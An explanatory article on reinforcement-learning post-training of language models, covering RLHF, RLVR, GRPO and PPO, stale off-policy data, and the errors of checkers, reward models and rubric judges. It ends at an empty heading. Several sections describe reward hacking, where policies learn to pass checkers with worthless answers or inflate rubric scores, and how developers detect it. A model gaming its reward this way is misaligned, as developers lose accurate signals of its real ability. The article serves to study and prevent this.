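# Training language models on verifiable rewards and preference feedback together: mixing the signals, keeping large off-policy runs stable, and self-improvement in mathematics and code

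## What the training loop does and where the two rewards come from

A large language model first learns to predict text. Its developers run it over a very large body of writing and adjust its weights until it gives high probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The resulting model can continue a document, but it answers questions unreliably. Developers then train it further in a second phase, called post-training. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers. They then use reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers, an outside procedure scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

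In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a prompt, including the reasoning and any calls to outside tools. Its score is called the *reward*, which can come from a preference scorer or a checker. A *preference scorer* is a second, learned model that predicts which responses people would prefer. A *checker* is an ordinary program that compares an answer with a known one or runs tests on code, and the score it computes is a *verifiable reward*. Training on preference scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and training on verifiable rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

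Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, write both methods in the same notation:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the policy's responses. In RLHF, the reward $r$ is the output of the preference scorer. In RLVR, it is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In practice, RLVR also differs from RLHF in that models usually write out a long chain of reasoning before the answer.

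### One step of training

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a training step as a loop. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, and the current policy writes a group of rollouts for each one while the software records the probability the policy gave to every token it chose. The checker or the scorer gives each rollout a number. The algorithm turns these numbers into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than its baseline. The trainer then runs the policy again over the finished text to get its current token probabilities, computes the loss and updates the weights. Generation and training usually run in separate programs, so the trainer must also send the new weights to the generation software before the next batch.

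Generating the rollouts takes most of the time, because the policy produces them one token at a time, while the later pass over a finished rollout processes all its tokens at once. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model that DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), was trained for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of 512 rollouts.

### A score learned from comparisons

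Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set out what became the standard recipe for RLHF in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), building on earlier work on summarisation. About 40 hired contractors wrote example answers, which the team used to fine-tune GPT-3. The contractors also ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model, the simplest kind of preference scorer, on these rankings. Finally, the team optimised the policy against the reward model's score.

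People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a mark, and the training loss reflects this. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. For each pair, the reward model gives the preferred response $y_w$ and the other response $y_l$ a score, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

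$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the score of the response the contractors preferred relative to the other.

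This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing and a single score has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to shift the scale by hand so that their contractors' example answers averaged zero. The preference labels are also noisy. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and in a separate experiment, reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose labels were not in their training data. The signal was still useful, as labellers preferred the outputs of the largest trained model to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

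### A score computed by a program

A checker needs no training. Lambert and colleagues, who introduced the name RLVR in *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, kept the RLHF objective and put a function in place of the reward model:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 10$. The name is younger than the practice, and they described the method as a simpler form of existing work on bootstrapped reasoning and on learning from code execution. Their training set held roughly 30,000 prompts. For grade-school mathematics, the program took the last number in the response and compared it with the reference. For instructions with a testable constraint, such as a required length, each type of constraint had its own function. Other checkers do more work. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*,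 describe mathematical checkers that parse an answer into a symbolic expression, simplify it and test whether it is equivalent to the reference, so that 0.5 can match 1/2. For competition programming, DeepSeek compiled the code and ran it against a fixed set of test cases.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero applied this signal at scale. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and rewarded the base model only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. Its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are open to *reward hacking* in long runs, meaning that the policy finds ways to score highly without doing what the score was meant to measure. Programs could not check helpfulness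 and harmlessness, so DeepSeek used preference scorers for these in a late stage of training the full DeepSeek-R1 model.

### From scores to advantages

A reward by itself gives no direction. A score of 0.7 may be a triumph on a hard question or a poor result on an easy one, and the algorithm needs a baseline to tell which. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, gets its baseline from a value model, a further network that learns to predict the reward still to come from the text so far. Writing $V(s_t)$ for that prediction at token $t$ and $r_t$ for the reward at that token, the usual advantage is

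$$A_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Each $\delta$ is what happened at that token minus what the value model had predicted. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, set the weight given to later $\delta$ values, and the *Tulu 3* runs used $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The drawback of this design is that the value model is a second network, typically about as large as the policy, which needs its own memory and training. It also has to predict a reward that arrives only at the last token.

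Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek removed the value model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group itself as the baseline. If the rewards are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token in the rollout receives the same value.

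If two of eight rollouts on a mathematics problem reach the right answer, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433=+1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433=-0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation gets +1.62 and −0.54.) If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success gets a stronger push than a common one. The size of the reward doesn't affect the advantages, because with $\alpha=10$ in place of 1, both the numerator and the denominator grow tenfold. The method also doesn't distinguish between steps, so a wrong rollout whose first nine steps were sound has all nine marked down along with the tenth.

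If all eight answers are wrong, the mean reward is 0 and so is every advantage. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) The eight rollouts take as much compute to generate as any others but contribute nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight are right. For a problem that the policy solves once in fifty tries, a group of 16 is entirely wrong 72% of the time, and even a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, is entirely wrong 27% of the time. Some trainers drop these groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) follows DAPO, a GRPO variant, and keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Unanimous groups can also mislead people monitoring a run. Verma nearly stopped a healthy run, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition problems, because 70% of its steps showed no reward and no loss,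 although the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps.

A preference scorer almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so almost every group produces a training signal. But if eight equally bad responses score between 0.50 and 0.52, the formula divides by their tiny standard deviation, which makes these differences count as much as the gap between right and wrong in the example above.

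PPO and GRPO can each be used with either kind of reward. Shao and colleagues first ran GRPO with a learned reward model, which they had trained on labels derived from answer checks. This GRPO run raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. The *Tulu 3* runs used PPO with a checker, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero combined GRPO with checkers.

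### The clipped update

An advantage gives the direction of a change. How far to go is a separate matter, and it depends on the *importance ratio*, which for token $t$ of rollout $i$ is

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}$$

The numerator is the probability that the current policy assigns to the token, and the denominator is the probability it had under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that generated the rollout. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the rollout was generated and has 0.15 now. The ratio is 1.5, and weighting the token by 1.5 corrects for the old policy having sampled it less often than the current one would. For a whole rollout, the ratio is the product of the ratios for its tokens, which can quickly become extreme. If a rollout has a thousand tokens, each with a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000.

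In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues wanted to take several update steps on the same batch of data. With the plain objective this often led to destructively large changes. Their remedy was to limit the benefit from any one token:

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

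Clip holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, with a suggested $\varepsilon$ of 0.2. For the earlier token that started at probability 0.10, in a rollout with advantage +1.73, the objective rewards raising the probability only up to 0.12. Above that, the clipped term is the smaller of the two and stays constant, so raising the probability further doesn't increase the objective. In a rollout with advantage −0.58, the objective rewards lowering the probability only down to 0.08.

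Taking the minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. Suppose the token belongs to a bad rollout but its probability has risen to 0.15. The unclipped term is $1.5\times(-0.58)=-0.87$ and the clipped term is $1.2\times(-0.58)=-0.70$, so the minimum is the unclipped term, whose gradient pushes the probability back down. On seven simulated robot-control tasks, clipping with $\varepsilon=0.2$ reached an average normalised score of 0.82, while the same method with neither clipping nor a penalty scored −0.39, worse than a random policy. Those policies were networks with two layers of 64 units, so the results are better evidence for clipping in general than for any particular setting for language models.

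GRPO keeps the clipping, replaces the advantage with the group version, and adds a penalty:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i\sum_t\frac{m_{i,t}-\beta D_{i,t}}{G\,|y_i|}\Big],\qquad m_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is the clipped term for token $t$ of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts for a prompt, $y_i$ is rollout $i$, $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens, $D_{i,t}$ measures distance from a reference model, and $\beta$ is the weight on that distance. The average runs over prompts and over groups of rollouts from $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Published recipes change many of these details. *Reasoning Curriculum* divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead of by each rollout's length. In the first reinforcement stage of R1, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which lets the ratio rise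 to 11 before it is clipped, because a lower value cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt the model.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

The distance in the last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

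The KL divergence is zero when the current policy $\pi_\theta$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Averaging over all possible responses is infeasible, so GRPO estimates the divergence from the sampled tokens. With $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for a token, the estimate is $D=u-\log u-1$, which is never negative. For example, a token that the reference model gives probability 0.25 and the current policy gives 0.5 contributes 0.19. The estimate is right on average if the tokens come from the current policy.

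Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a similar penalty from the reward at every token to stop the policy from over-optimising the reward model. A reward model is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy near them. This reason is weaker when the reward comes from a checker, and recent systems have weakened or dropped the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used $\beta=0.04$, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model with separate Instruct and Thinking variants, omits the penalty and cites several recent large open systems that do the same.

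The penalty may still protect abilities that the checker does not measure. In *Tulu 3*, policies trained on grade-school mathematics with weaker penalties moved further from their starting point, and their average score across all evaluations usually fell. Those runs used PPO and short responses, so they don't establish whether the same holds for long reasoning, but they show that training with a verifiable reward on one task does not guarantee good performance on others.

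### On-policy, off-policy and the slowest rollout

Training is *on-policy* when the policy learns from text generated with its current weights. It is *off-policy* when the text came from another policy, most often an earlier version of the same model. The *behaviour policy*, written $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in the formulas, is the model version that generated the text, together with its sampling settings and software. *Staleness*, or lag, is the number of updates by which the behaviour policy trails the policy being trained. When the two policies are identical, every importance ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

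Most runs are a little off-policy by design. In *DeepSeekMath* the policy took a single update after each round of generation, so its ratios stayed at 1. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches, with one update for each. By the last batch, the policy was 15 updates ahead of the one that had generated the rollouts. The ratio and the clip are there to handle small drift of this kind.

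Training runs accept larger lags to avoid waiting for long rollouts. In a synchronous run, training starts only when the last rollout is complete. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that generation took 63 to 87% of each iteration in three production workloads, with the highest share for Kimi K2, a model of about a trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Responses ranged from a few hundred tokens to 96,000. In one workload, a handful of very long responses accounted for nearly half of the generation time, while most of the hardware was largely idle.

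Much smaller models show the same pattern. In *TIDE*, Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics and database queries. When they trained on the queries with eight H200 GPUs, 99% of rollouts finished within 36 seconds, but the last one took 157 seconds. Across their four configurations, idle GPUs and half-empty batches wasted 17% to 40% of the GPU hours in each step.

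In asynchronous training, one set of GPUs generates rollouts continuously while another updates the weights using whatever rollouts are ready, so neither has to wait for the other. The *Tulu 3* team used this approach in 2024, and the Mellum2 trainer draws its batches from a continuously filled buffer. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that a run is easier to spread over several data centres if it can tolerate longer gaps between weight transfers. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawback as a mismatch between the policy that generates the data and the one that learns from it. Short rollouts also finish first, so they can be overrepresented in the early batches.

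Better engineering can make it practical for some runs to wait for their slowest rollouts. Jacob and colleagues start training on finished rollouts while the slow ones continue, and delay only the weight update. This keeps the data on-policy and made their runs up to 1.36 times as fast. Qin and colleagues also stayed on-policy and raised generation throughput by 44 to 104% through better scheduling and faster decoding. With either method, however, a step still can't end before its longest rollout does, and faster decoding shortens only part of the delay when a rollout includes slow calls to outside tools. Many developers therefore accept some stale data at large scale.

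Training a policy on both rewards at this scale involves three tasks. The first is to mix the verifiable reward, which is exact but unavailable for many prompts, with a preference reward that is available for every prompt but can be exploited. The second is to keep the run stable while some of its data is stale. The third is to supply new problems, because the checker's reward provides no gradient on problems that the policy always or never solves.

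## Testing the checker and the preference scorer before training on them

If a checker marks a correct answer wrong, GRPO makes that answer less likely, just as it would a real mistake. If a preference scorer overrates long answers, the policy learns to write long ones. Developers can find many such faults before a run by testing the checker and the scorer on responses whose quality they already know and counting the errors.

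A checker can mark a correct answer wrong (a *false negative*) or a wrong answer correct (a *false positive*). Its *recall* is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Many papers instead report *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, which also depends on how many of the test set's answers were correct.

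### Two error rates on the same 750 answers

Tao and colleagues measured both rates on 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard for a program to compare. Three language models answered each problem, giving 750 responses. The reported accuracies suggest that about half were correct. The team tested three rule-based checkers, a language model trained to compare answers, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model for mathematics. They counted a reward model score at or above a chosen threshold as an acceptance.

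| Scorer | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: math_reward, from the training library verl | 10.1% | 0.3% | 9.8 |
| Rules: math_verify, as packaged in verl | 68.4% | 0.0% | 68.4 |
| Rules: the separate Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 37.0 |
| Language model trained to compare answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 43.2 |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 45.3 |
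| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 50.7 |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 44.3 |

Two of the rule-based checkers have the same name, but their recall differs by 30 points. A published error rate is therefore a poor guide to the version installed in a particular training run.

The last column has a direct meaning for training. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, write the average verdict $J$ of an imperfect judge as

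$$\mathbb{E}[J\mid S]=(1-q)+(p+q-1)\,S$$

where $S$ is 1 if the response really succeeds and 0 if it fails, $p$ is the share of successes that the judge accepts, and $q$ is the share of failures that it rejects. Since $1-q$ is the false-positive rate, $p+q-1$ is recall minus the false-positive rate, and it equals the average difference in reward between a right answer and a wrong one. A perfect checker gives a difference of 1 and a coin toss gives 0. The best checker in the table keeps 68% of the full difference although it misses almost a third of the correct answers. The reward model keeps about half at best.

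This measure treats the two errors as interchangeable, but they affect training differently. False negatives remove the training signal from correct solutions or even discourage them. In the earlier example, two of eight rollouts were correct and each received an advantage of +1.73. If the checker misses one of them, the other gets +2.65 and the missed one gets −0.38, so the update discourages a correct solution. If the checker misses both, all eight advantages are zero. With independent errors, that happens 81% of the time at a recall of 10.1% and 10% of the time at a recall of 68.4%. The real figures are probably higher, because the checker compares all eight rollouts with the same awkwardly written reference answer and tends to reject the correct ones together.

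False positives train the model to hack the reward. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the checker accepts one, that answer receives a normalized advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. A scorer usually accepts a wrong answer because of some feature of the text, and training makes that feature more common, whereas random errors would largely cancel out over many batches. The false-positive rate can therefore rise during a run above the value measured beforehand.

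False negatives are also common outside deliberately difficult test sets. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong, on problems from a large public training set. Two language models both classified 87,000 of them (38.5%) as correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. (The paper's abstract gives 38.5% as a share of all responses, but it is a share of the rejected ones.) The most frequent cause was ordinary language in either the model's answer or the reference answer, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. Early in training, the checker found no correct rollout for about 50% of prompts, while the true share was about 35%, so for roughly 15% of prompts the policy solved the problem but learned nothing from it.

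### Accurate checkers that fail during training

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on four mathematics data sets. Precision was above 99%, but recall averaged 86% and fell to 78% on one of the harder sets. Recall also fell as the models producing the answers became stronger, because they solved more complex problems whose answers the rules could not match. A rule-based checker can therefore reject a larger share of correct answers as the policy improves.

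One remedy is to have a language model re-examine the answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues did this with an off-the-shelf model of 1.5 billion parameters while training a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for rules alone. They then fine-tuned the small model for checking, which raised its recall on the rejected answers from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

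In training, the improved checker did worse. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's reward for the same kind of responses dropped steeply. The policy had learned to produce answers that passed the checker despite having no mathematical content. The run's best checkpoint scored 55.6%, barely above the result for rules alone, and the run eventually collapsed.

Huang and colleagues then ran a test that any developer could run before training. They paired 471 problems with 13 kinds of deliberately worthless answer and counted how often each checker accepted them. The model with the best accuracy on ordinary answers accepted 28.5% of one kind. A 3-billion-parameter model that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning accepted at most 1.1% of any kind in the main results. When they used this second model in training, its reward stayed within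 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. That is a single run, but it agrees with the worthless-answer test, whereas choosing by ordinary accuracy would have selected the wrong checker.

The off-the-shelf model accepted more than 20% of several kinds of worthless answer, but the policy trained with it showed no hacking. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the checker's flaws. If so, the absence of hacking with a small policy does not show that the same checker is safe to use with a stronger one. Despite this danger, learned checkers are sometimes unavoidable. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares training with both types of checker and finds that a strong model-based checker matters most when the answers are hard to verify.

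Developers can also change the problems to suit the checker. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes changes to both for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The team extended its rule-based checker to accept more notations, which reduced false negatives, and fixed a parsing fault that had caused false positives. It removed questions whose reference answer the checker could not parse. It also rewrote questions to specify units, precision and physical constants, because a judge was inconsistent about whether 3.51 m/s matched a reference of 3.5 m/s. Finally, it dropped questions with guessable answers, where even a perfect checker would reward lucky guesses and so train the policy to guess.

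### Validating programming tasks

Each coding task has its own set of tests, which serves as the checker. A fault in one task's tests may not appear in any other's, so developers have to validate tasks one by one. Reflection AI validated two families of task in different ways.

The software-engineering tasks mostly came from past changes to real projects. An agent restored the project to its state before the change and wrote a program to verify the requested behaviour. This verifier had to fail before the reference change, which ruled out tests that always pass, and pass after it, which ruled out broken environments. It also had to reject any change that broke existing features.

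Tests that meet both conditions can still reject a different correct solution or accept an incomplete one. Reflection AI used two auditing agents to look for these faults. One searched for reasonable readings of the task description that would lead to solutions the tests rejected and, where practical, wrote such a solution and ran it. The other listed the requirements before it saw the hidden tests, then tried to write incomplete solutions that passed. The team discarded tasks that failed these audits.

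In the second family, the policy works through a command line. A script containing the reference solution had to score 1 in all five attempts, and a script that did nothing had to score 0 in all five. These trials usually catch frequent faults but can miss occasional ones. A verifier that wrongly fails the reference solution half the time has a 3% chance of passing all five attempts, but one that fails it a tenth of the time has a 59% chance. The team then gave an adversarial agent a catalogue of known hacks, asked it to earn full reward without properly solving each task, and removed every task on which it succeeded. The remaining tasks withstood that agent, but a policy that makes millions of attempts may still find hacks the agent missed.

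Some hacks appear only during training, so Reflection AI kept checking for them during its runs. It graded software patches in a separate environment, where changes the policy had made to its own workspace had no effect. A model-based judge then examined each patch that passed the tests, and any patch it classified as a hack received zero reward. A hack the judge misses still receives full reward, while a legitimate patch it wrongly rejects becomes a false negative. When the team saw a new hack during a run, it removed the affected tasks. Across all domains, filtering for quality and difficulty cut a pool of several million tasks to nearly one million.

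### Kinds of preference scorer

Most of what a preference scorer judges has no reference answer, so its errors are harder to count than a checker's. The usual test is to give it responses that people or strong models have already ranked and measure how often it agrees with the ranking.

The *scalar reward model* described earlier reads a response and outputs one number. A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes its judgement as text, often as a comparison between two responses. A *rubric judge* is a language model that works through a list of criteria for the prompt, and a program combines its decisions:

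$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares scorers of these types on two benchmarks, taking some figures from public leaderboards.

| Scorer | Type | RewardBench v2 | RM-Bench |
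|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Scalar reward model | 84.1 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron, 32B | Generative reward model | not reported | 86.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Judge without a rubric | 72.3 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Judge without a rubric | 80.0 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Judge with rubric, overall score and code checks | 85.1 | 91.1 |

The small scalar model beats much larger general-purpose judges, which suggests that training on comparisons matters more here than size. The combination in the last row roughly matches it without any human preference labels, although it relies on GPT-5 to write the rubrics. Its largest gain over the same judge without a rubric is on precise instructions, where the RewardBench v2 score rises from 61.8 to 71.0. A program can count words or find a forbidden phrase more reliably than a model can.

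Splitting a judgement into many criteria has a statistical benefit and a cost, which Dash and colleagues work out. If the judge's errors on $K$ criteria are independent, the variance of their average is at most $1/(4K)$, so a longer checklist gives a steadier reward. In practice the errors are partly correlated and the gain is smaller. The cost is partial credit: a response that meets nine of ten requirements earns about 0.9 even if the user needed all ten. For a response that fails overall, the checklist gives an update closer to the ideal than a single yes-or-no verdict does when

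$$\big(1-q'+\alpha'\Delta\big)^2+\frac{1}{4K}\le 1-q$$

where $q$ is the share of failed responses that the single verdict rejects, $q'$ is the same rate for individual criteria, $\alpha'$ is the value of $p+q-1$ for individual criteria, and $\Delta$ is the share of criteria that the failed response meets. Suppose $q=0.8$, $q'=0.9$, $\alpha'=0.8$ and $K=10$. A poor response that meets two criteria gives 0.09 on the left and 0.2 on the right, so the checklist is better. A near miss that meets nine gives 0.70, and the single verdict is better. Checklists therefore help most when responses are still far from complete.

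The same team tested using the policy as its own judge. Training can then raise the reward without improving the responses, by making the judge more lenient. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, which is consistent with the judge having drifted towards accepting everything. Keeping the judge separate from the policy stops training from raising the reward this way, but not in the other ways described below.

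Scorers also differ in how well their outputs suit the advantage calculation. Reflection AI found that when its judge gave each response an absolute score, the scores within a group covered only about a quarter of the range. The judge did better when it compared each response with a fixed reference response and chose one of five levels of preference. The team kept the order of the two responses the same for every rollout of a prompt, so any bias towards the first position affected the whole group equally and cancelled out. The judge was still biased towards long responses, so the team subtracted a penalty for length.

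### Over-optimisation

A preference scorer can rank ordinary responses well and still mislead a policy that trains against it for a long time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). People were too expensive to consult throughout training, so the researchers let a large "gold" reward model stand in for them. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

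$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before training, so $d$ measures how far the policy has moved. The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The researchers could keep $\alpha$ the same for every size of proxy, while $\beta$ changed smoothly with size, and larger proxies allowed more improvement before the decline.

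The pattern seen with those scalar reward models has also appeared with rubrics, even though rubrics state openly what earns credit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps they also graded answers to separate medical test questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72% by step 600. With science rubrics, the stronger judge's score dropped from 67.5% to about 46%. The reward on the training rubrics did not reveal either decline, averaging 98% and 95% over the last 200 steps of these runs.

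The stronger judge might of course be the biased one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a useful way to think about this, by splitting a judge's score into parts:

$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the response, $B$ is the judge's bias, for example towards long or flattering answers, and $\epsilon$ is noise. A bias that is the same for every response is harmless in GRPO, because subtracting the group average removes it. A bias that varies between responses is harmful because the policy can raise its reward by increasing $B$ while $r_{\text{true}}$ stays the same or falls. By the same reasoning, a constant bias in the stronger judge could not make its curve turn down while the other rose. Yang and colleagues accept that a bias that changes with the policy could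 do so, so they also looked at the responses, which had become more uniform and template-like.

Their remedy is to hide a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion is rewarded every time. On the science questions, this raised the average score from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. The peak scores barely changed, though, and all three runs declined after their peaks. The method reduces the loss in score from stopping late, but a developer who can afford the stronger judge would gain more by stopping at the peak.

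Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two causes of the decline. The first is a judge that applies the rubric badly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge, and compared the verdicts with those of three leading models. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all the medical criteria it judged, and GPT-OSS-120B about 5%. Errors were more common among the criteria newly credited since the previous checkpoint. The share of these credits that all three reference models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

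In most of the wrong credits, the judge accepted part of a compound requirement, gave credit for something the response only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the required one. The mix of these mistakes was nearly the same for both judges, but the weaker judge made them about seven times as often.

The second cause is the rubric itself. Even after training with the stronger judge, models that compared responses using the medical rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while the same models without the rubric preferred the original policy on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to criteria that rewarded including something, and less than 9% to criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should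 mention, but listing every way it could mislead is nearly impossible. A better judge would not have solved this, because the judge was applying the rubric correctly. The experiment used one run per setting and model-based references throughout, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Developers can look for this fault in advance. In its tasks on professional documents, Reflection AI had one judge compare finished work with the rubric and another decide whether the work achieved its purpose, and it treated disagreement as a sign of a faulty task. In *DeepRubric*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a separate model keep, revise or drop each rubric, which left 9,064 of about 10,000. *RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs rubrics before training. Scalar reward models need their own protection. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang,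 Liu and colleagues (2026) found that leading defences struggled on prompts unlike the reward model's training data. They also found that training the reward model on separate scores for several qualities, alongside the usual comparisons, made it more robust.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign to monitor during training that takes fewer resources than a panel of strong judges. The policy writes answers while shown the rubric, and they measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is hidden. This gap narrows as the policy learns the rubric's requirements. In all four main runs, the measure tracked the reference panel's scores with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point fell within 100 steps of the panel's. With the weaker judge, the training reward was still rising at that stage.

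### Calibration against people

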